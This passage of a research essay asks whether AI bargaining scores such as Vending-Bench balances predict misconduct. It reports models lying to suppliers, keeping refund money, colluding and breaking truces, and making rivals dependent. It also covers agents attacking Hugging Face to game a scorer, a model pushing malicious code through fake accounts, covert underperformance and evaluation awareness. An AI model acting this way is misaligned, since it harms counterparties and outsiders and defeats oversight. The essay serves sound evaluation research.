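Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were not in Andon's top ten in September 2026. The tenth-place model had $7,343, so both presumably earned less. Andon calls GPT-6 Sol the first GPT model it has seen lie to suppliers, so GPT-5.6 Sol counts as not having lied to them.

Among the models with a known balance, the six that lied averaged $10,723 and the three with no known lies averaged $10,886. Including Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, one in each group, would lower both averages. The table records only whether Andon found lies, not how often each model lied, but it shows no sign that lying goes with higher earnings.

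Individual lies did save money. Claude Opus 4.6 falsely told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, and got a 40 percent price cut, according to Claude World. Inc. reports that the model also cited competitors' quotes, which Andon says the model had invented. The suppliers are AI models too, and may be easier to fool than a human wholesaler who can check such claims by phone.

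Other misconduct was worth less. In TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Opus 4.6 promises a refund for an expired Snickers bar, then keeps the money because "every dollar matters". In its review of the year, Opus 4.6 estimated that avoiding refunds had saved it hundreds of dollars, a small part of $8,018. Measuring how much lying contributes would require putting a dollar value on each lie. *AutoVend* cites a simulated online shop called Business Arena, whose developers trace gains and losses to particular actions, and the same could be done for a vending machine.

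### Similar profits, different honesty

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol come from the same company and generation, and their balances are only about 7 percent apart, at $15,515 for Astra and $14,428 for Sol. Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods they had never charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. A tester could not have told from the balances alone which model did these things. Sol also earned about 50 percent more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not lied to suppliers. But Astra earned still more without lying to them, so Sol's growth is not good evidence that lying increased its profit.

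Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 make a better case for treating the score as a warning sign. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports finding none of the deception or power-seeking that the company had seen in recent Claude models, although 4.8 still joined cartels. Opus 4.8 was also a much worse negotiator than 4.7, which talked suppliers down to about half the price that 4.8 accepted. The more honest model got worse bargaining results, as we would expect if the score detects deceivers.

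But Opus 4.8 also made many mistakes that honesty doesn't explain. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It left its machine mostly empty. In the arena, where customers almost always buy the cheapest option, it charged far more than its competitors for a Coke and wrote about "premium positioning" when sales stopped.

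Andon also re-ran Opus 4.8 with its reasoning effort lowered from "Max" to "High", and it did much better, though still worse than 4.7. At "Max" it used about five times as many reasoning tokens and compacted its memory more than twice as often, so Andon suspects that it was forgetting things. The score therefore changed a lot with a setting that has no obvious connection to honesty. If Andon was already using its September rule for counting lies, the forgetting may also have made Opus 4.8 look more honest than it was, since true prices would have left its context sooner. Forgetting probably doesn't fully explain the apparent honesty, however, because Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, summarises Anthropic's tests as showing quite a large improvement in honesty across the board.

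Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in every one of its six arena games, and its successor, Opus 5.5, never did. Opus 5.5 also earned $1,947 less in solo runs, but there is nobody to form a cartel with in those runs, so the difference doesn't show how giving up cartels affected profit. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds, so a developer can apparently remove one kind of misconduct without removing another.

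The ranking also depends on whether there are competitors. Working alone, Opus 4.7 earned $10,937 and GPT-5.5 earned $7,524. In the arena, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7, and Blockchain News reports that it used cleaner tactics.

### Price floors and broken truces

Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of how GPT-5.6 Sol broke a pricing agreement with its competitors in the arena. It was competing against Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

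Suppose customers want 300 bottles and split their purchases evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each seller sells 100 bottles and makes $65. By dropping to $2.14, Sol makes a cent less per bottle but can sell all 300 and make $192, while the others sell nothing until they respond. As with Cicero's promises, the sequence of events doesn't establish whether Sol already planned to break the agreement when it proposed it, but the short time between the proposal and the price cut makes an honest change of mind harder to believe.

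TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. But TechFeed reports that Sol finished first in the arena with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The truce counts are also hard to compare without knowing how many truces each model made, because a model that makes more truces has more to break.

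Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran on its own, where it could lie to suppliers but had no truces to break. It came second in the three-way contest, where it did break its truces. Some of the press misreported these results. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) says that Opus 5 won with $11,182 "only by repeatedly lying and breaking deals". Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also gives $11,182 as the outcome of the three-way contest.

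High prices and friendly emails can both mislead someone looking for collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion is defined by how sellers would react to a price cut. In a real cartel, the others would cut their own prices enough to make undercutting unprofitable. Sol's price floor included no such retaliation to stop Sol itself from undercutting it. One of Opus 4.8's agreements was closer to the definition. Opus 4.8 raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent and recorded that the collusion had "held perfectly". It also frequently threatened competitors with a price war if they strayed from an agreed price. A simple count would give its cartel and Sol's floor equal weight.

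The count can also miss collusion. NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and dividing products between sellers.

Profit is no better as a measure. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports prices and profits for AI pricing agents, with profits scaled so that 0 is full competition and 1 is a monopoly. When asked only to maximize profit, the agents reached 0.44 at an average price of $1.67. When also asked to avoid collusion, their profits fell to 0.19, but their average price rose to $1.90, close to the monopoly price of $1.93. Someone who checked only the profits would have thought the instruction had worked, even though customers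 were paying more.

### Making a rival dependent

In the arena, unlike in a single sale, a model can seek power by trying to control the businesses it competes with. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In its reasoning, Fable 5 wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

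Other Claude models behaved similarly. Andon reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, used supply leverage to dictate a competitor's prices. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 set itself up as a wholesaler, though its job was to run a vending machine. According to TechFeed, it offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied it.

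These are the clearest candidates for power-seeking in any of the bargaining tests. A wholesaler whose competitors rely on it can influence what they do for the rest of the year, and they may find it hard to leave. But such control may not go beyond what the task needs. The goal is to end the year with as much money as possible, and both selling stock to a competitor and keeping its prices up serve that goal. An ambitious human manager with the same instructions might do the same.

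A tester could check whether a model seeks control for its own sake by making control unprofitable. A dependent competitor is worth very little with a week left in the simulated year. If the model still paid to keep a competitor dependent, the instruction to maximise its balance couldn't explain why.

A model's bank balance does not reliably indicate whether it makes such plans. Opus 5 made them and had the third-highest balance in the table. Fable 5 also made them but finished the arena behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so a tester who investigated the models with the highest balances first would have reached it last.

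### Trying a cut-off at $10,000

Suppose a tester had decided to treat any model with an average balance of at least $10,000 as a likely deceiver. Andon's findings on lies to suppliers then sort the eleven models as follows:

| | Lied to suppliers | No lies found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 or more | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Less than $10,000 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| All | 7 | 4 | 11 |

The false alarm is GPT-6 Astra, and the three misses are Opus 5.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. Four of the five flagged models had lied, but so had seven of all eleven. Picking five of the eleven at random would give about a 35 percent chance of getting at least four that had lied.

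The $10,000 cut-off performs worse if misconduct includes price-fixing and broken truces as well as lies. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 then count as offenders, leaving only Astra and GPT-5.5 clean, assuming that Astra did not collude. The cut-off flags four offenders and misses five. Of the models it flags, 80 percent misbehaved, compared with 82 percent of the whole group, so knowing that a model had passed $10,000 would not help a tester predict misconduct.

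Changing the threshold doesn't help much. At $9,000, the tester catches five of the seven models that lied and raises two false alarms. At $15,000, the only model above the threshold is the one that never lied.

A fixed threshold of $10,000 would not be useful for long in any case. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month, so every new leading model will soon be above the threshold, however it behaves. Andon also gives margins of error of $2,094 on the average for Opus 5, $1,181 for Opus 4.7 and $1,338 for GPT-5.6 Sol, each large enough that the model's true average could be on the other side of $10,000.

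### Whether a clean model could still deceive

Calling Astra a false alarm assumes that a model is safe if it didn't lie. Shevlane and colleagues' cautious rule is to judge a model by what it could do, however it usually behaves. A model that bargains well enough to run a business better than any other model may also be able to deceive a supplier when it has a reason to. Astra's honesty in the vending business may not carry over to other work, either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reports that Astra covertly underperforms on safety research tasks.

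This is a fair objection to the word "alarm", but the score is still a poor measure of the ability to deceive. Astra made its money without lying to suppliers, so its balance doesn't show how convincingly it could lie. The misses are also harder to excuse if the score is supposed to measure that ability. Opus 4.6 used a false claim to get 40 percent off, and Opus 5.5 worked out a complete false price list by arithmetic. Both plainly have the ability, yet both fall below $10,000. To measure it, a tester would have to instruct every model to deceive its suppliers and then compare the prices it got with those from an honest run. Such a test could be built on Vending-Bench with a different prompt and a different score.

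A model's reasons for behaving well also matter. Andon found that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it usually seemed worried about the consequences. In one case it wrote that colluding was "risky and probably against the rules, so I'll skip that". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused to collude on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. If a model behaves well to avoid punishment, its record in a supervised test is weak evidence of how it will behave unsupervised.

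Fable 5 raises the same worry. It lied and colluded, but would not commit insurance fraud even when Andon tried to make it do so. Andon speculates that Fable 5 avoids acts that are easy to detect rather than those that do more harm.

### The prompt and the simulation

The prompt must account for some of the misconduct. A model told that only its balance counts is partly following instructions when it ignores a refund request. According to *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, the arena prompt that Andon used for that model also threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. Instructions like these make it risky to generalize from the results about how dishonest a model is.

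The instructions are less of a problem for comparisons between models, as long as every model gets the same ones. GPT-5.5 and Astra were also trying to maximise a bank balance, and they didn't invent quotes. Still, models may differ in how literally they take a prompt, and small changes in wording can matter a lot. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) compared two prompts and found that one produced higher prices and profits, along with more written concern about price wars. In the certification paper's experiments, telling agents that someone would monitor them lowered their profit index from 0.44 to 0.28, though the margins on those figures overlap.

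The obvious control is to rerun Vending-Bench with an added sentence telling the models to be honest and obey the law. If the models stopped lying and their balances stayed the same, that would mean dishonesty had been earning them very little.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test or simulation, is harder to correct for. Andon says that Opus 4.8 often showed this awareness. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that treats the task as a game may be no more dishonest than a person bluffing at poker. In that case, its lies in the simulation would overstate how dishonest it would be with real suppliers.

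A model that recognises the simulation may also behave better in it than it would outside, because it suspects a trap. Opus 4.8, for example, wondered whether the simulation contained some penalty for collusion, and noticed that agents had a tool for reporting each other's unfair behaviour. Knowing only that a model recognised the simulation is therefore not enough to decide whether to adjust its lie count up or down.

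The poker comparison also doesn't fit everything Fable 5 wrote. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability", which a player would not need if they thought the rules allowed collusion.

Shops with real customers could help show whether a model misbehaves only in simulation. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, where agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers. Andon assesses the agents' misbehaviour separately from their capability, including power-seeking, deception and exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. A model that invents quotes in the simulation but stops when the customers are real would be much less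 worrying than one that continues.

### How far a handful of runs can go

Each of these verdicts rests on very few runs. A model that lies in 39 percent of its runs would still have a 5 percent chance of telling no lies in a sample of six. Each run involves thousands of messages, so a habitual liar would have many opportunities to lie, but a model that lies only in unusual circumstances could easily seem honest.

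Some of the differences between models could also be luck. Andon ran 24 more business simulations because five arena games were too few to judge Fable 5. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Two equally collusive models would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose coordination. But Andon found that a larger share of its emails concerned coordination as well.

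The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is much harder to explain by chance. Opus 5 formed cartels in all six of its games, and Opus 5.5 formed none in its four. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, that result would happen less than 1 percent of the time. They faced different opponents, and neither of Opus 5.5's opponents colluded. But that can't explain why Opus 5.5 thought of colluding about thirty times and rejected the idea each time.

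### Anthropic's verdict on the same model

In late July 2026 Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The Andon results reached the press five days later, and TechFeed describes them as a direct challenge to that claim. Andon found that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes and broke more truces than either opponent. TechRepublic reports that it paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six arena games.

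The two findings can both be true, because an audit that averages over many situations can give a low rate to a model that is honest with its users and lies mostly to commercial opponents when it has a profit target. Opus 4.8 did well in both places, so the two methods don't always disagree. Results can also differ between versions of the same simulation, and Opus 5's misconduct was more pronounced with competitors than without them. A company that wanted Opus 5 to buy its inventory would learn more from Andon's transcripts than from either Anthropic's average or the $11,182 result.

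## Whether bargaining scores predict misconduct elsewhere

A high bargaining score is useful as a warning only if high scorers also misbehave when they aren't bargaining. Two incidents in July 2026 raise the question of whether such a score would have predicted real misconduct. In both, AI agents working on cybersecurity exercises acted against outsiders and put social pressure on others in the process.

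### Agents that recruited one another

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to write to each other on a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later let three outside researchers study the transcripts. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a rough division of labour in which one agent handed out hundreds of assignments and the agents that took them on often delegated parts to others.

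Some agents acted as recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left for their own exercise and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin that exercise. One recruiter argued that the other agent had no score left to lose, while the result would help hundreds. A good negotiator similarly presses someone who has a poor alternative to a deal.

A negotiation score might have reflected the recruiters' skill. But the experiments also needed volunteers, whose sacrifice would have lowered their scores on any test that counts only an agent's own winnings. Most bargaining tests also set agents against each other, whereas these agents shared a goal. The closest precedent may be So Long Sucker, the betrayal game in which Gemini 3 Flash robbed other models but took turns with copies of itself.

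METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had received exercises that a flaw in the benchmark made impossible to solve. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three researchers, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

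The agents also misread the scorer. Within hours they could produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. The agents were like a buyer who offers $95 to a seller who would have taken $40. With a better theory of mind, they might have left Hugging Face alone, but they might also have cheated unnoticed.

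No public ranking could have warned of the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove it was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI could have tested the prototype's bargaining privately, but what it would have found is unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, accounted for about 5 percent of the activity. Its middling balance on Vending-Bench and its clean record with suppliers there would not have singled it out.

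### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

The other incident looks much more like a bluff. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing whether models could retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The accounts gave a false impression of what other people wanted, as the bicycle seller's imaginary rival buyer did.

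eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation to see how much this mattered (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model continue in a simulation and, separately, asked it about the maintainer.

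With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking in every sample even with 16. When the researchers also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from a drive to complete the task.

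Six of the seven models in the replays, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked even though they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The number of models that contradicted themselves depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear contradictions only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

A questionnaire would therefore have made Mythos 5 look safer than it was. Bargaining tests at least record what a model does, and their transcripts can contain the same kind of excuse, as when Claude Fable 5 dismissed a Vending-Bench customer as part of the simulation. A tester who read that transcript might have wondered how Anthropic's other models would treat people they took for simulations, but Fable 5's low bank balance alone would not have raised that concern.

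### Vending profits beside simulated attacks

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of samples. The rate was far lower for the Claude models released after it, at 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

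Better training may explain the fall, but the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2 percent of samples. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment.

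Mythos 5 is not among the eleven models in the Vending-Bench comparison, but six of the other seven are, in exactly the same versions:

| | Vending-Bench balance | Lies to suppliers | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None found | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | None found | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | 0% |
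| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None found | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below $7,343 | None found | 8% |

The rank correlation between balance and attempted attacks is about 0.35, but with only six models the true figure could be anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.9. Without GPT-6 Astra, the correlation falls to about −0.15. Astra's attack rate is also the hardest to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs the model stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would with a real target.

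Lying to suppliers didn't predict attacks any better than bargaining scores did. The two models that lied attempted attacks in at most 1 percent of samples, while three of the four with no known lies did so in 7 to 32 percent. Six models are too few to show that honesty in trading goes with more attacks. A low attack rate also doesn't always mean a model objects to attacking. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 decided against it, they mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm to anyone.

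### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Hacking is a specialised skill, so a test of cheating on everyday work might be a fairer comparison. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes such a test. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

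The table lists these results beside the closest Vending-Bench results. The cheating rates for the Claude and Grok models come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model on the tracker | Runs with cheating | Nearest model on Vending-Bench | Balance | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
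| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None found |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Claude Fable 5 | Below $7,343 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Same version | $9,235 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Same version | $10,537 | Yes |

Only Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 match exactly, and two models are too few to establish a correlation. Grok 4.7 cheated about twelve times as often as Opus 5.5 but earned only $1,302 more, a difference that could easily be luck given how much balances vary between runs. Andon found that both models lied to suppliers and neither colluded with competitors, so a tester who had read its findings wouldn't have expected such a large gap in cheating.

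The other three rows, in which OpenAI's models earn the most and cheat the least, are weaker evidence because new versions can behave very differently from old ones. Opus 5.5, for example, stopped forming cartels as its predecessor had. A model's maker may also matter more than its balance, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. PieArena's business-school cases don't help, because its 13 models are all older than the ones in the table.

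A record of cheating may be a better warning sign than success in negotiations. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) presents the argument that such a model is a greater concern when the stakes rise. InternetUA also mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

### The part that general ability plays

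If more capable models bargain better and misbehave more, a bargaining score could predict misconduct only because it tracks capability. The evidence that more capable models misbehave more is mixed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, but that more capable models did not try more often. It gives no coefficient for this relationship, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the analysis covered five models.

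Attempted attacks on outsiders seem to rise with ability among models from the same company. The rate rose from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and from 8 percent for Opus 4.8 to 60 percent for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that weaker models may run into practical obstacles more often. Attacking a software project takes much more skill than looking up an answer, so an attack rate depends on both what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

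A researcher can allow for ability with a partial correlation. If *B* is the bargaining score, *M* the rate of misconduct and *G* general ability, the correlation between *B* and *M* among models of similar ability is

(*r*ᴮᴹ − *r*ᴮᴳ · *r*ᴹᴳ) / √[(1 − *r*ᴮᴳ²)(1 − *r*ᴹᴳ²)].

Duffy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between Diplomacy scores and Chatbot Arena ratings. If bargaining and ability are correlated that strongly, and misconduct correlates at 0.4 with bargaining and 0.5 with ability, then the partial correlation between bargaining and misconduct, controlling for ability, is only 0.11. Almost all of the apparent warning from bargaining scores would come from ability, which testers already measure in other ways.

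### What a proper test would need

The studies of Diplomacy, business-school cases and vending machines compare winnings with conduct inside the same game, so they can't show how well winnings or conduct predicts misconduct elsewhere. Honesty in one game was a poor predictor of honesty in another, and it is probably a worse predictor of whether a model will attack a stranger's software.

There is one good reason to expect some deception to carry over from bargaining to other settings. Shi and colleagues argue that misleading habits from training are limited by what the training covered, while strategic deception is limited only by what the model can do. A model that invents a rival buyer because it copied haggling in its training data may never do anything similar elsewhere, but one that worked out that a false belief would serve its goal could deceive anywhere. A useful study would therefore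 record each model's private plans and the facts it knew, as the best bargaining tests do, and check separately whether winnings, lies and planned lies predict misconduct elsewhere.

The study would also have to use the same model versions and prompts throughout. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment on 22 models where stricter instructions cut cheating on cybersecurity tasks from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Four of the models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt, so wording can change the models' ranking as well as the overall rate. Recording how often each model suspects it is being tested would help show whether a low rate of misconduct reflects good behaviour or caution during tests.

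Finding enough models may be the hardest part. A study would need about 29 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5 percent significance level, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Gray Swan's cheating test covers 20, enough to detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more. These figures are optimistic, because models from the same company share much of their training and so aren't fully independent. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by training many copies of one model to bargain under different rewards, then testing how each copy behaves as an agent.

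## Whether safety frameworks could use a negotiation threshold

AI companies cannot wait for a study of 85 models before deciding what to release. Several have committed in advance to capability thresholds, which are levels of tested ability at which they will add safeguards. None of the main public frameworks uses a negotiation score as a threshold. OpenAI came closest. Until April 2025, it rated its models for persuasion, partly by testing whether they could con another model out of money.

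### OpenAI's persuasion category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) listed persuasion as one of four kinds of catastrophic risk to track. It rated a model's persuasive ability by the quality of human persuasion the model could reproduce at almost no cost. A model at the Low level was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and one at Medium was as persuasive as typical human writing or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A model at High had the effect of a "country-wide change agent", and one at Critical could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

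OpenAI would release a model only if these ratings were Medium or below after safeguards, and would keep developing it only if they were High or below. Tests of deception and social engineering counted towards the persuasion rating, so a skill close to negotiation could in principle have stopped a release.

In its system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) describes the two games it used for this rating. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist, and GPT-4o plays a mark who has just received $100 and has instructions to spend it rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations per model and calculated how often the mark paid anything and how much of the available $100,000 it handed over.

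GPT-4.5 got a payment most often, in 57 percent of conversations, while OpenAI's deep research agent extracted the most money, at 21 percent of the total. GPT-4.5 often asked for small sums, such as $2 or $3. A model that gets $3 in 57 of 100 conversations collects $171 out of a possible $10,000, or 1.7 percent. A model could therefore exceed a threshold based on how often it gets paid while staying below one based on how much money it collects.

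MakeMeSay resembles the codeword game that Shevlane and colleagues described. The manipulator receives a secret word, such as "crate", and tries to make the other model say it first. Afterwards the other model learns about the game and guesses the word. The manipulator wins only if the other model said the word and guesses wrong. GPT-4.5 won 72 percent of games. Deep research, which was the best at extracting money, won 24 percent, fewer than GPT-4o.

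OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion and released it. OpenAI did not say in the system card what score on either game would have raised the rating to High. It is hard to see how it could have chosen one, because the games measured effects on GPT-4o while the rating levels described effects on people and elections. OpenAI also wrote in the card that it was reconsidering its approach, since real influence also depends on personalised content, wide distribution and repeated exposure.

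### Why OpenAI dropped it

Seven weeks later OpenAI removed the category. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible path to harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Existing tools must be unable to cause that harm, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

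OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, but did not discuss each criterion. It argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would now handle these risks through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

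Some outsiders objected. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be changing its approach and might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that persuasion was no longer even a research category, OpenAI's label for risks it is studying but does not yet track.

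The change matters less than it seems for the risk of a model turning on its overseers, because two of the new research categories address much of that risk. One, called Undermining Safeguards, includes a model deceiving its overseers and colluding with the models that monitor it. The other includes a model acquiring resources to survive and replicate. But OpenAI dropped the manipulation of outsiders, which is the part that bargaining games come closest to testing.

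### The revisions of 2026

New laws soon led OpenAI to cover manipulation again. In May 2026 it published a second framework (OpenAI, 2026) to show how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework stayed in force as the foundation.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The category covers influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. Unlike the other three, it has no levels. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

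The three tiers for loss of control are closer to the traits a negotiation score would have to detect. A Tier 1 model may subtly underperform on a test when instructed to. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection, including by people or programs that monitor its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model can acquire resources even while others try to stop it. OpenAI describes most of this scale as exploratory too, and the scale does not include bargaining.

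Later that year, OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold affected how the company developed its models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the Critical level. This evidence, together with the attack on Hugging Face, led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The company also began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first at that level.

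The Critical level describes a model that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That ability is clearly dangerous, and a model that takes 60 percent of the surplus in a property sale has not shown anything comparable.

OpenAI was still rewriting its rules in the autumn. The changes it announced in August concerned monitoring, alignment and security. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, called for structured safety documentation before each large reinforcement learning run and said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, covers containment, monitoring and other safeguards from training to release.

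### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the EU code

Under the EU code, companies that provide the most capable models commit to assessing harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. But a company can meet that commitment without running a bargaining test, as OpenAI's preference for monitoring shows.

In 2025, Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its own framework, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Phuong and colleagues had tested Gemini models for persuasion and deception on human participants in 2024. The models tried to win people's trust, talk them into clicking a link, convince them of falsehoods or persuade them to give up money. The money test comes close to producing a negotiation score, but Google DeepMind did not make it a trigger.

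Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has focused on chemical and biological weapons and on models that could automate AI research. In 2024 the company said it did not yet understand the risks of highly persuasive models well enough to make commitments about them.

### Nine tests of persuasion, seven winners

The companies' caution looks reasonable given how poorly persuasion tests agree. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests, including MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, on the same 15 models. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.25. Among the five most capable models, which safety frameworks mainly concern, it was zero.

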